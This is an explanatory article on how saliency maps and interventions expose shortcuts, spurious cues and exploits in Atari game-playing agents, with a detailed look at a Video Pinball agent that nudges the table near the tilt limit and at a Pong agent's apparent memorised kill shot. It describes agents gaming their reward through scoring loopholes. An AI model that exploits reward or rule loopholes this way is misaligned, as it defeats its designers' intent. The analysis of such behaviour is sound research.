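# Shortcuts and unintended cues in Atari agents, and what saliency maps revealed of them

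## How Atari agents see the game, and how saliency maps are made

An Atari agent is a neural network that plays a video game for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, using the picture on the screen. Researchers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and a training program adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more points more likely. The network starts with no concept of a ball, a paddle or an opponent, and nobody gives it one. Its designers convey what they want only through the score, and an agent can score highly by playing in ways they never intended. Some agents rely on a shortcut, a way of choosing actions that works in training but fails when an incidental feature of the game changes.

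Researchers cannot detect a shortcut from the score as long as the game stays the same, so they have tried to find out what the agent's choices depend on. They usually use a saliency map, a picture that marks how much each part of the screen affects, or contributes to, the network's output. The conclusions a reader can draw from a map depend on the network's inputs and outputs and on how the map is computed.

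### What goes in and what comes out

Most later work builds on a design from the AI company DeepMind. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design on seven games and beat all earlier methods on six of them. The console produces a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels, which their program turns grey, shrinks and crops to a square of 84 by 84 pixels that roughly covers the playing area. Because one still picture does not show which way a ball is flying, the program stacks the four most recent frames, giving the network 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values. The network has no access to the internal variables of the emulator, the program that imitates the console.

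For each action that the game allows (between 4 and 18, depending on the game) the network puts out one number, the action value or Q-value. This number estimates the reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less:

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Apart from an occasional random move, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

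The reward at each step is the change in the game score, but during training Mnih and colleagues kept only the sign of that change, so every gain counted as +1 and every loss as −1. This clipping let them use the same settings for games with very different scoring scales, but the network cannot learn to prefer a 200-point target to a 10-point one. Clipping is therefore the first explanation to consider when an agent passes up a large prize.

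Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a different design, called actor-critic. At each step, their network receives a single grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels and a memory of 256 units carried over from earlier frames, so it can detect motion only through that memory. It outputs a probability for each action (the actor) and one estimate of future reward (the critic). The softmax function computes the probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per action. The probability of action a is e^u(a) divided by the sum of e^u over all actions, where u stands for the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect how the agent plays.

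An agent's design affects what a saliency map can cover. A map over four stacked frames includes evidence of motion, while a map over the current frame omits whatever is already in the agent's memory. If cropping removes a counter at the edge of the screen from the input, the agent cannot use it as a cue.

### Blurring a patch and measuring the change

Early saliency maps for game-playing agents used the gradient to mark the pixels where a tiny change in brightness would alter the network's output most. Greydanus and colleagues found these maps hard to read because, they argued, the most effective tiny change often produces a frame the game could never show. They instead blurred a small patch of the frame, a change that is easier to interpret because it gives the network less exact information about where things are in that patch. This is called a perturbation method because it changes the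 input and measures the effect on the output.

The computation begins with an ordinary run of the network on the current frame I, which gives the logits u. The program then makes a blurred copy A of the whole frame, picks a point, and mixes the two pictures with a mask M. The mask is strongest at the chosen point and fades with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of five pixels. Pixel by pixel,

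disturbed frame = I × (1 − M) + A × M.

A run of the network on the disturbed frame, with its memory of earlier frames left as it was, gives new logits u′. The saliency of the point is half the sum of the squared changes:

S = ½‖u − u′‖²

Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel across and down, which took 256 (16 × 16) extra runs per frame, and enlarged the resulting grid to the size of the screen. Replacing the logits with the critic's value estimate V gives a separate map, with S = ½(V − V′)².

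Suppose an agent can move up, stay or move down, with logits (2.0, 0.5, 0.1). Blurring a patch changes them to (1.0, 0.9, 0.1). The logits change by 1.0, 0.4 and 0, so S = ½(1.00 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.58. The probability of "up" falls from about 73 to 43 per cent and that of "stay" rises from 16 to 39 per cent, so "up" remains the most likely action.

The value 0.58 measures how much blurring this one patch in this one frame changes the raw outputs. Squaring removes the sign, so S does not show which action the patch favours. It also does not show whether the agent would have acted differently. If an agent has logits (1.0, 0.9, 0.1) and a blur swaps the first two, S is only 0.01, yet the preferred action changes. A blur that adds 1 to every logit gives S = 1.5 but leaves every action's probability unchanged.

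Dark areas of the map need to be interpreted as carefully as bright ones. The agent may depend heavily on an object but remember its earlier positions, so blurring it for a single frame has little effect. Blurring also changes nothing deep inside an area of uniform colour, so an empty stretch of screen scores zero even if the right move depends on its being empty.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested how well such maps track what an agent has learned in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They used four agents that output Q-values, which take the place of the logits in S. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after for 1,000 screens from each game. The blur maps changed rather little when the output layer was randomized, although they ought to change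 a great deal, since that layer turns everything before it into a choice of action. Using black patches instead of blur hardly altered this result, but a formula based only on the chosen action made the maps far more dependent on the output layer. Huber and colleagues suspect that S, because it adds up the changes for all actions, includes general disturbance in the outputs as well as changes specific to the chosen action.

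They also tried the reverse, starting from a fully obscured screen and uncovering 84 pixels at a time, most salient first, to measure how quickly the agent's original output returned. In Ms. Pac-Man, with black as the cover and the Q-value as the output, the blur maps scored 0.66 on average, compared with 0.53 for random maps and 3.08 for maps that Huber and colleagues had made by blacking out patches. With random noise as the cover, neither kind of map beat random maps, which scored 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the blur maps and 0.54 for the black-patch maps. Scores varied widely from screen to screen, and Greydanus and colleagues had developed the blur method on actor-critic agents, so these results don't show that it fails in its original use. They do suggest that a perturbation map should be read as a record of the agent's sensitivity to one kind of damage.

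### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, involves no disturbance of the picture. It takes one output of the network and divides it among the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied it to agents of the DeepMind design. They begin with the Q-value of the action that the agent rates highest and treat that number as the relevance of the output neuron. Then they work backwards, one layer at a time. The relevance R(j) of a neuron j goes to the neurons i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z(i,j), where a contribution is usually the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j:

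R(i) = Σ over j of [ z(i,j) / Σ over i of z(i,j) ] × R(j)

The fractions for each neuron j add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance as the layer above it. The relevances of all the pixels therefore add up to the Q-value.

Several rules satisfy this conservation requirement. For the Atari agents, Lapuschkin and colleagues chose one that counts only positive contributions (α = 1, β = 0 in the notation of that family of rules). If a neuron has relevance 3 and its inputs contribute 4, 2 and −1, this rule assigns the inputs 2, 1 and 0, while the general formula above assigns them 2.4, 1.2 and −0.6. Both sets add up to 3, so conservation alone does not determine a single correct map. The positive-only rule also cannot show evidence against an action when the Q-value is positive, because no pixel can then receive negative relevance.

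Lapuschkin and colleagues use a different rule for the lowest layer, because black pixels, which fill much of an Atari screen, have a brightness of zero and would otherwise receive no relevance. They divide the relevance in proportion to the squared weights, giving each pixel the share w(i,j)² / Σ w(i,j)². This lets LRP mark an empty area, which blurring cannot do, but it makes the map less sharp because brightness plays no part in this last step. Each neuron in the first layer covers a patch of eight by eight pixels, and its relevance spreads over the patch according to the learned weights alone, so the map may be unreliable when two objects lie a few pixels apart.

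To draw the map, they add up the relevance of the four frames, divide by the largest absolute value and enlarge the result to the size of the screen. The strongest point in every map therefore has the same intensity. Colours show relevance only relative to other pixels in the same map, so equally bright spots in two maps may stand for very different amounts of relevance.

A pixel's relevance is its share of a Q-value. Huber and colleagues stress that a Q-value reflects both how good the situation is, whatever the agent does next, and how much better one action is than the others. Suppose the Q-values for left, right and staying put are 10.0, 10.2 and 9.9. The agent moves right, and the relevance in the map adds up to 10.2, but the Q-value for right is only 0.2 higher than the one for left. A bright spot in the map may therefore reflect a promising position and have no bearing on the choice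 of move.

LRP explains the output the network produced on the actual picture, so relevance doesn't measure how the output would change if the picture changed. For example, erasing a spot that holds a tenth of the relevance may not lower the Q-value by a tenth. To learn what erasing it would do, a researcher has to make an intervention, a deliberate change to the game or its picture, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

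### Clever Hans and the horse photographs

Animal psychologists learned the value of interventions from the case of a horse named Hans. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans, who appeared to do arithmetic and gave his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans gave 50 correct answers out of 56 when he could see the questioner and 2 out of 35 when he could not. He was responding to signals that people gave without knowing it. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* (Schmidjell, Range and colleagues, 2012) lists jerks of the head and the orientation of the body among these signals. Some critics have objected that Pfungst completed only half of the test, because he removed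 the cue but never managed to get predictable wrong answers by deliberately giving false cues.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers, programs that sort photographs by what they show, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically and applies a linear rule to the summary. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector model, but their LRP maps were very different. The network's map placed the relevance on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's placed most of it in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a source tag, a small copyright mark.

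Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector model no longer classified the picture as a horse. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car, the model classified it as a horse. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. The test score did not reveal the problem because the test and training photographs came from the same collection and both included the tags. The flaw had been in a popular benchmark for almost a decade.

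The network had its own weakness, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they looked through LRP maps for all twenty classes. The network accepts only square images, so they had filled out the borders of the photographs by repeating the edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually added a strip of plain blue sky, which became one of the cues the network used to recognise them. They found this only after a program had sorted the maps into groups of similar ones. Filling the borders in a different way then strongly affected the network's output.

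### Cue, exploit and proxy goal

Writers on these agents tend to group different failures together. Greydanus and colleagues describe agents that earn high rewards for the "wrong reasons" and use "overfit" for those that take advantage of accidents in either the environment or the reward function. Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss the horse tag alongside an agent that scores in Video Pinball by nudging the table. The tag is a spurious cue, a visible feature that accompanies the quantity that matters during training but does not determine it. Nudging is an exploit, a strategy that earns real reward through a weakness in the game's rules or scoring. A proxy goal, which differs from both, is an aim that coincides with the intended one in training but can diverge from it later.

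The difference is easier to see in an invented game, where the player steers a boat among rocks and earns a point for touching a swimmer who drifts across the water.

Suppose a flag on the shore always points in the direction of the drift. If the agent steers the boat by the flag rather than by the swimmer's own movement, it relies on a spurious cue, as a Pong agent does if it follows the computer-controlled enemy paddle instead of the ball. If a programmer then reverses the flag, the boat heads for the wrong side of the swimmer, misses, turns and tries again. The agent is still steering for the swimmer but misjudges where the swimmer will be.

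An agent could also find an exploit with the flag unchanged. If the designers expected one touch per rescue and programmed the game to award a point for every touch, the agent could score by rocking the boat against the same swimmer for the whole game. It would be reading the screen correctly, and its points would be real. Once the programmer changed the rule so that each swimmer counted once, the same behaviour would earn almost nothing, even though the screen looked the same. Atari agents found such exploits before the field used deep networks. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier agents, evolved with a method called HyperNEAT, that exploited design flaws in several games after repeated training on identical sequences.

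As an example of a proxy goal, suppose that the swimmer stays close to a buoy in every training game. An agent could learn to head for the buoy instead of the swimmer, and nobody would notice, because going to either one produces the same score. If the programmer then moves the swimmer to the far end of the screen, the boat still avoids every rock, but it goes to the buoy and stays there, with the swimmer in plain view.

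A saliency map would be more helpful in some of these cases than in others. If it highlighted the flag, that would be a good reason to try reversing the flag. For the agent with the exploit, the map might highlight the boat and the swimmer, which is also what one would hope to see from an agent playing as intended. A highlighted buoy would be ambiguous, since an agent that pursues only swimmers could still use the buoy as a landmark for finding them.

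If the boat follows the buoy wherever the programmer puts it, the buoy could be the agent's goal, or the agent could be treating it as a sign of the swimmer. This intervention alone won't show which. The first interpretation is better supported if the boat also reaches the buoy from new starting points and around new obstacles, and keeps doing so when the swimmer is close by and easy to reach.

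## Video Pinball: scoring by nudging the table

Lapuschkin and colleagues found what looks like an exploit in Video Pinball. Players score points when the ball hits targets, and they use flippers at the bottom of the table to knock it back up. Their agent outscores human players but seems to do so without using the flippers. It steers the ball by nudging, or jolting, the whole table.

Atari tells players to nudge the ball with the joystick, but not so much that they cause a "tilt". After a tilt, the ball in play scores no more points, and the player loses any extra balls already won. An agent that relies on nudging to score therefore has to limit how much it nudges.

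### How the agent plays

The agent is a deep Q-network, slightly larger than DeepMind's 2013 version. Its first layer has 32 pattern detectors, which move across the shrunken screen four pixels at a time. Two more layers, with 64 detectors each, combine these patterns, and a layer of 512 units then feeds the output layer, which computes the Q-values. The agent chooses a new action every four frames, but one action in ten is replaced with a random one, even after training.

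Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps with the two LRP rules described earlier, the positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0) in the upper layers and the squared-weights rule (w²) at the input. Under these rules, an object gets relevance only if it lies within the patch covered by a first-layer detector that contributed to the Q-value. Each patch is about 20 pixels high and 15 wide on the original screen. If the flippers are dark on the map, the detectors over that whole part of the table contributed little.

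At the start of a game, most of the relevance is on the ball and a pipe at the top right of the table. The agent nudges the ball towards this pipe, using bounces off other parts of the table, and gets it through exactly four times. Each pass scores points, and the fourth also earns an extra ball. Atari symbols at the bottom of the screen show the count. One appears after each pass, and the middle one turns into an X after the fourth. Relevance appears on these symbols while the count rises.

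The screen then flashes white once, and the relevance moves from the symbols to another pipe at the top left. The agent nudges the ball across the table and bounces it up and down through this second pipe, scoring each time. A pass on the left scores as much as one on the right, and it also raises a counter that adds to the bonus the player gets when the ball is lost. Throughout, the flippers stay dark in the maps, and the agent never causes a tilt.

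In a recording of about 95 seconds by Lapuschkin and colleagues, the agent spent roughly half the time at the left pipe before it made a mistake and the ball bounced away. It then had to get the ball under control again, although they describe the scoring at the pipe as going on indefinitely. They do not say whether one of the random actions caused the mistake.

They also see long-term strategy in the agent securing an extra ball before building up the bonus. This may give the agent too much credit. If training reduced every reward to its sign, as in the original DeepMind set-up, a large bonus counted for no more than a small one. The reward for an extra ball is also delayed, since the ball brings in points only after the agent has lost the current one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, for example, a reward 300 decisions away counts for about 5 per cent of the same reward now. The agent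 may instead have learned one habit for screens without the X and another for screens with it.

The symbols probably matter. The network receives only four frames at a time and has no other memory, so it cannot count how many times the ball has gone through the pipe. If it behaves differently after the fourth pass, it must be responding to something on the screen. The symbols are the obvious candidate, although the score changes as well. A programmer could test this by drawing the X after the second pass without changing the game's real count. An agent that relies on the X should then leave for the left pipe two passes early.

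### What the maps added to watching

Anyone watching the game can see the ball pass through one pipe four times and then bounce through the other. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that it is much harder to see that the agent ignores the flippers, and that an observer without saliency maps would need to watch many more games to conclude this. Their claim is plausible, but they did not compare people who had the maps with people who had only the recordings.

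The saliency maps helped start the inquiry. After long training, relevance was concentrated on a few pixels around the high-scoring targets and no longer fell on the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues then inspected the games in which such maps occurred and found the agent nudging the table. A map alone could not have shown this, because a nudge is an action, and its map could highlight the same ball and pipe as the map for a flipper stroke.

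Dark flippers in the saliency maps do not show that the agent doesn't use them. A flipper is always in the same place, so a network can learn to strike when the ball reaches a certain spot without using the flipper's pixels. An agent that plays excellently with the flippers might produce maps in which they are equally dark. Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated the average relevance of each object's pixels relative to the whole frame for Breakout, but they give no such figure for the flippers in Pinball. Because they scale each map to its own brightest point, a small amount of relevance could look like none.

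The simplest way to settle whether the agent uses the flippers would be to log its actions and count the flipper commands. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the documentation for the Atari emulator, gives separate numbers to joystick movements with and without the fire button. A researcher would first need to establish which of these commands move a flipper and which nudge the table. Some flipper commands should appear by chance, because 10 per cent of the agent's decisions are random. If three of nine available commands moved a flipper, random choice alone would produce flipper commands in about 3.3 per cent of decisions (0.10 × 3/9). A much higher rate would count against the published account, at least if the extra commands came when the ball was near the flippers.

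Masking the flippers would test whether the agent needs to see them. A program could paint over them in the picture sent to the network while leaving them working in the game. If the agent played as before, it would not need to see the flippers, though it might still be using them. A fall in the score would be harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar patch might itself disturb the network. A patch of the same size elsewhere on the table would provide a comparison. A more direct test of whether the agent uses the flippers would be to leave the picture alone and replace every flipper command with "do nothing". On the published account, this should barely affect the score.

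A programmer could test how much the agent depends on nudging by making the tilt limit stricter in steps. The agent's score should stay about the same until the limit reaches the agent's usual rate of nudging, then fall sharply. A human player who nudges would also lose some points, so the agent should be compared with a player, or another agent, that can use the flippers instead. The test would also show how close to the limit the agent normally plays. Some of its nudges must come from the random actions, so it probably stays at least slightly below the limit.

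Lapuschkin and colleagues report none of these checks for Pinball, and there appears to be no published follow-up that does. They did alter the pictures to test the horse tag, and they ran a longer series of tests on the aeroplane photographs. Their account of Pinball is based on saliency maps and watching the agent play. It is probably right about the nudging, which is visible in the game, but at least the action counts are needed to support the claim that the agent completely ignores the flippers.

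### Is it cheating?

In the main text of their paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues group the nudging with the horse tag as behaviour that people would consider cheating, and they write that the agent learned to "abuse" the tilt threshold. They are more lenient in an appendix that directly addresses whether this is cheating. There they argue that the agent keeps to the rules of the game and maximises reward, as it was trained to do. People may also follow unwritten rules of fair play, but an agent has no reason to do so unless somebody builds them into the game or the reward.

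The press release described the strategy even more favorably. The version from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?* (2019), presents Pinball and Breakout as examples of unexpectedly "smart" strategies. In it, Wojciech Samek, one of the paper's authors, says that the AI "clearly understood the concept of the game" and found a low-risk way to collect points. The Berlin version, Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), puts quotation marks around "understood".

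Atari's description of the game supports the lenient view. The player's goal is to avoid losing the ball and to build up a high score, and the agent does rather well at both. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention another agent, from a boat-racing game, that circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The designers of that game wanted the boat to race, and points were a poor substitute for racing, whereas a pinball player is trying to score points. Still, Atari also says the game requires skilful control of the flippers, and an agent that never uses them bypasses the skill the designers had in mind.

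Pinball players might not object to the nudging. In *Machine manipulation*, a pinball newsletter issue from The Ball is Wild, the writer calls shaking and lightly punching the machine an essential part of play, but says people outside the hobby see it very differently. Samek says in the press release that the system sometimes intervenes in ways a real player would not. If he meant the nudging, the difference is how much the agent depends on it, since real players nudge too.

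Game designers have more reason to object to the endless scoring. The website Game Developer has advice for makers of pinball software on balls that get caught in a loop and keep hitting targets, which a player might happily leave running for hours. The suggested fix is for the software to keep a list of, say, the last hundred targets hit, search it for repeating patterns and nudge the ball out of any loop it finds. The advice is about a ball that loops by itself, whereas the agent has to keep steering, but a similar rule could interrupt the scoring at the left pipe without changing the tilt limit.

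Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the agent to perform well only until someone updates the game to prevent excessive nudging. They also say that a player using this strategy on a real table would probably lose, because the machine tilts after a few strong movements. Both predictions are reasonable, and a stricter tilt limit would test the first. Both could hold even if the agent is not cheating, because an agent can follow every rule and still learn a strategy that relies on a single threshold in the software.

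### Sorting the maps by machine

A person can inspect a few dozen relevance maps closely, but a data set may produce thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to inspect the groups. It sorts relevance maps rather than the original pictures because a model may give the same answer for two similar pictures for different reasons.

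The program first computes an LRP map for every picture. It then shrinks the maps to a common size, which for the photographs was a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each holding the summed relevance of its area. Grids of 5, 10 or 50 cells a side gave similar results. Next it links each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps. The links go into a table W, which has a 1 wherever either of two maps is among the other's nearest neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. A second table, D, lists how many links each map has. Subtracting one from the other gives the graph Laplacian:

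L = D − W

The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers calculated from the table, indicate how many groups there are. Suppose there are six maps in two groups of three, each linked only to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The number of zeros equals the number of separate groups. If one link joins the two groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now zero, but a second is still small, and the jump from 0.44 to 3 shows that the maps still fall into two fairly distinct groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this jump an eigengap. In practice they used a normalised version of L, which lets them compare sets of different sizes.

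A standard clustering program then assigns each map to a group. As an optional last step, t-SNE plots the maps in two dimensions, with similar maps close together. A person still has to examine the groups and judge whether the network's strategy in each one is sound. On the horse photographs, SpRAy separated four strategies of the Fisher vector model: one used the horse and rider, one used the hurdles at riding shows, and two used the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures.

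SpRAy exposed the padding cue in the aeroplane photographs. The eigenvalues for this class had unusually large gaps, and the chart showed a small, separate group of maps with strong relevance along the padded top and bottom edges.

They then tested the cue by making the pictures square in five other ways: cropping the photograph, mirroring its edge, or filling the border with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. On average, all five lowered the network's "aeroplane" score on photographs of aeroplanes. Noise lowered it most, while sky blue lowered it less than cropping and much less than random colours. In two of the photographs they show, sky-blue borders raised the score slightly, although the blue did not match the real background.

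The reverse test used photographs without aeroplanes. A plain border of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. Plain borders had a larger effect on about 3,800 wide photographs, which need strips at the top and bottom, than on about 900 upright ones, which need them at the sides. That fits the training pictures, since photographers pointing a camera at the sky tend to leave rooftops and trees out of the frame.

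These tests make a much stronger case than the maps alone, because they add the cue as well as removing it. They also show that the cue has limited influence. The network relies mainly on the aeroplane itself, and the relevance over the photograph hardly changed when noise replaced the plain border. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera system watching the sky with this network might report many aeroplanes that are not there, but they did not test this. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) continued this line of work on image models in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*.

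Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to 941 points in time from the 95-second Pinball recording. The game pictures broke up into many small groups, while the relevance maps formed about three larger ones. The eigenvalue gap was less marked than for Breakout. One group of maps covered the early play around the right-hand pipe, about 30 per cent of the recording. The other two came from play around the left-hand pipe, one with the ball high and one with the ball low. These two were halves of the same up-and-down movement, so the three groups did not correspond to three strategies.

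Lapuschkin and colleagues had already identified these phases by eye, so SpRAy confirmed them but did not discover the exploit. We would also expect some grouping by phase in any recording of a game, because consecutive moments look similar. Nothing in the left-pipe groups marks them as a loophole, because a legitimate way of scoring at the same pipe could produce very similar maps. A person would need to know the rules of pinball to tell the difference.

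## Pong: a winning shot that seemed to ignore the ball

The saliency maps agreed with what an observer could see in Video Pinball, but in Pong, Greydanus and colleagues used them to reject their first impression. Their agent plays the right-hand paddle against an opponent built into the game, and each side scores when the ball gets past the other's paddle. The agent won more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return.

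The agent was the actor-critic network with a memory described earlier. After 40 million frames of training, it seemed to lure the enemy paddle towards the bottom of the screen and then aim the ball at the top.

Greydanus and colleagues then made saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long. As the ball approached and the agent moved into position for the shot, its own paddle was bright on the map and almost everything else was dark, including the ball. After the agent hit the ball, only the ball was bright. They concluded that the agent hardly needed to watch the ball, because the ball and the opponent are fully predictable, and that it had learned a precise series of moves that almost always wins a point. They took this as evidence that the agent was not robust and had overfitted to one opponent.

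Greydanus and colleagues had been more cautious in a 2017 workshop version, writing that the agent attended to little besides its own paddle "probably because" the other movements were deterministic. The 2018 paper leaves out "probably" and adds the claim about overfitting.

The maps give some reason to keep the "probably". If the ball is dark before the shot because its path is predictable, it should also be dark afterwards, when its path is no less predictable. Greydanus and colleagues explain the later map by saying that neither paddle can change the outcome any more, which would account for the dark paddles but not the bright ball. They also found that saliency in Pong shifted slightly towards the ball as the agent improved over the course of training, whereas we would expect the opposite if the agent was learning to play without watching the ball.

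### What one blurred frame can miss

The agent may have been tracking the ball from memory. The blur affects only the current frame, so the network's memory still holds any information about the ball's path that it gained from earlier frames.

Suppose the ball is at heights of 20, 24 and 28 pixels in three successive frames, and the agent's paddle is at 22. After two frames, the network's memory contains a height of 24 and a speed of 4, which predict a height of 28 in the third. The network's estimate of that height is nine-tenths this prediction and one-tenth the height measured from the third frame. Both are 28, so the estimated gap between ball and paddle is 6. The logit for "up" is half the gap, the logit for "down" is the negative of that, and the logit for "stay" is always 0, so the logits for up, stay and down are (3, 0, −3).

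Suppose that blurring the ball makes the network read its height 2 pixels too high. Blurring only the third frame changes the estimate to 0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × 30 = 28.2. The logits become (3.1, 0, −3.1), and the saliency is ½(0.01 + 0 + 0.01) = 0.01. If all three frames are blurred, the network reads 22, 26 and 30. The memory now predicts 30 as well, so the logits become (4, 0, −4) and the saliency is 1, a hundred times as high.

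An agent that had memorized its moves would score 0 in both cases. An ordinary saliency map, which blurs one frame, would look almost the same for that agent as for the one that tracks the ball.

This objection doesn't explain why the agent's own paddle stayed bright, since the memory could hold the paddle's position too. The memory may be less reliable for the paddle than for the ball, because the paddle's position depends on the agent's latest moves, while the ball flies in a straight line between bounces.

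Greydanus and colleagues recognised that memory mattered, and in a preliminary experiment they shrank the values in the agent's memory by 1 per cent at each moment and measured how much its choice of action changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They warn that the agent may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that point.

Even without that problem, the result would fit both accounts. An agent that tracks the ball needs its memory most just before hitting the ball, but an agent replaying memorized moves also needs memory, to keep its place in the sequence. Shrinking all the values together does not show which kind of information they hold.

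### Was the game predictable?

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers got around this by having a game draw a new pseudo-random number on every frame, including the title screen, so that what happened next depended on when a person started to play. A computer program can start at the same moment and press the same buttons every time, which produces the same game.

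It isn't clear that the Pong agent played under these conditions. Greydanus and colleagues trained it through OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that offers several versions of each game, some with added randomness. The notebook released with their code runs their Breakout agent in a version called Breakout-v0. In the corresponding version of Pong, according to the Farama Foundation, each action lasts for a random number of frames, and the game has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent trained in that version, a long and precise series of moves would seldom have worked as planned.

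The win rate of "over 95%" also suggests that matches varied, if it counts matches rather than points. In a fully deterministic game, an agent that always makes the same choices would repeat the same match, so it would win either every time or never. However, the variation could have come from the agent rather than the game, because actor-critic agents often draw their actions at random from the probabilities they compute.

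### Agents that memorise

Agents can play Atari games by memorisation. Hausknecht and Stone compared two agents produced by simulated evolution. One evolved in fully deterministic games and was known to memorise sequences of actions, while the other evolved with an occasional random action. They tested both on 61 games with three kinds of added randomness, looking for a kind that would hurt the memorising agent but not the other.

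Starting each game after a random wait of up to 499 frames changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But the waits also harmed the other agent considerably. Replacing as few as 0.5 per cent of actions with random ones derailed the memorising agent. Repeating the previous action at random worked best, because it hurt the memorising agent just as much and had very little effect on the other.

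Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, developed this last idea into "sticky actions". At every frame, the game has a fixed probability, usually 0.25, of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A new action starts on time in 75 per cent of cases, one frame late in about 19 per cent and two frames late in about 5 per cent. If a shot depended on ten changes of direction, each made on exactly the right frame, all ten would be on time in only about 6 per cent of attempts (0.75¹⁰). *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) likens the effect to a human player's imperfect timing.

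To show what sticky actions detect, Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute, which records every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally departs from it to look for a better one. In the deterministic version of Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and a deep Q-network averaged 3,501. With sticky actions, the Brute's average fell to 308 and the network's only to 3,123. In each of the five games they tried, sticky actions cut the Brute's score by at least 60 per cent and changed the network's by no more than about 11 per cent.

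This is reassuring about deep Q-networks as a method, but it is weaker evidence about an agent like the one in Pong. Machado and colleagues trained the networks from scratch with sticky actions, so the comparison shows that such a network can learn to cope with unreliable timing, but leaves open whether one trained without sticky actions would cope if someone switched them on later.

Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions for both training and evaluation, and some have followed the advice. The research framework *Dopamine* (2018) turns them on by default, although they typically lower scores, and the experiments in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) all use them at 25 per cent. But practice is still divided. The Farama Foundation now registers two versions of each game by default, one with sticky actions, which follows the recommended practice,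 and one without, which it describes as the most popular. EnvPool, another program for running the games, leaves them off by default.

### Two related Pong agents

Members of the same research group later examined other Pong agents with recurrent memories, in games they describe as deterministic. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted an agent into a finite-state machine, in which each state has an action and each observation leads to a next state. They rounded the network's memory and its representation of the screen to a limited set of codes, then merged equivalent states. The agent won 21–0, and the smallest machine that matched its score had three states, one for each action, and ten kinds of observation. The current observation alone determined the next action, so this agent did not need its memory.

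Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that such small machines merged frames that look quite different to a person. The team kept the full machine instead, which had about 380 states for a Pong agent that won every point with a kill shot. After they collapsed every stretch without a choice, one decision remained. The agent reached it once per point and took one of three branches.

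The pictures that led to different branches were almost identical. A map of what separated them marked the ball and the tips of the paddles, and the cause was a tiny difference in where the ball starts in odd and even rounds. Danesh and colleagues then forced the machine to take the same branch every time, and it still won 21–0 without using the screen. The same change caused no loss of score in six other Atari games.

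The two analyses are compatible, even though one found an agent that did not need its memory and the other found one that did not need the screen, because in a game that repeats exactly, the picture and the time elapsed give the same information. The second result shows that a blind series of moves can win at deterministic Pong, as Greydanus and colleagues supposed. It also shows that a saliency map can highlight the ball even when the agent's use of it makes no difference to the score.

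But neither result shows what the network would do if the ball left its usual path. Danesh and colleagues built their machine from recorded play, and in a game that plays out the same way every time, replaying the button presses of someone who watched the ball closely would also win 21–0. They acknowledge that such a fixed plan exists for any deterministic game, but argue that a network need not learn one. When they tried Atari games with randomness, most of the machines' states were not shared between matches. They could not tell whether their method had failed or whether the agents had memorised many sequences and were choosing the closest one.

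### Tests that would separate the two accounts

The original agent could still be tested directly, because the study's code repository, *visualize atari* (Greydanus, 2017), includes the trained agents for download. Nobody appears to have published the following tests on the Pong agent.

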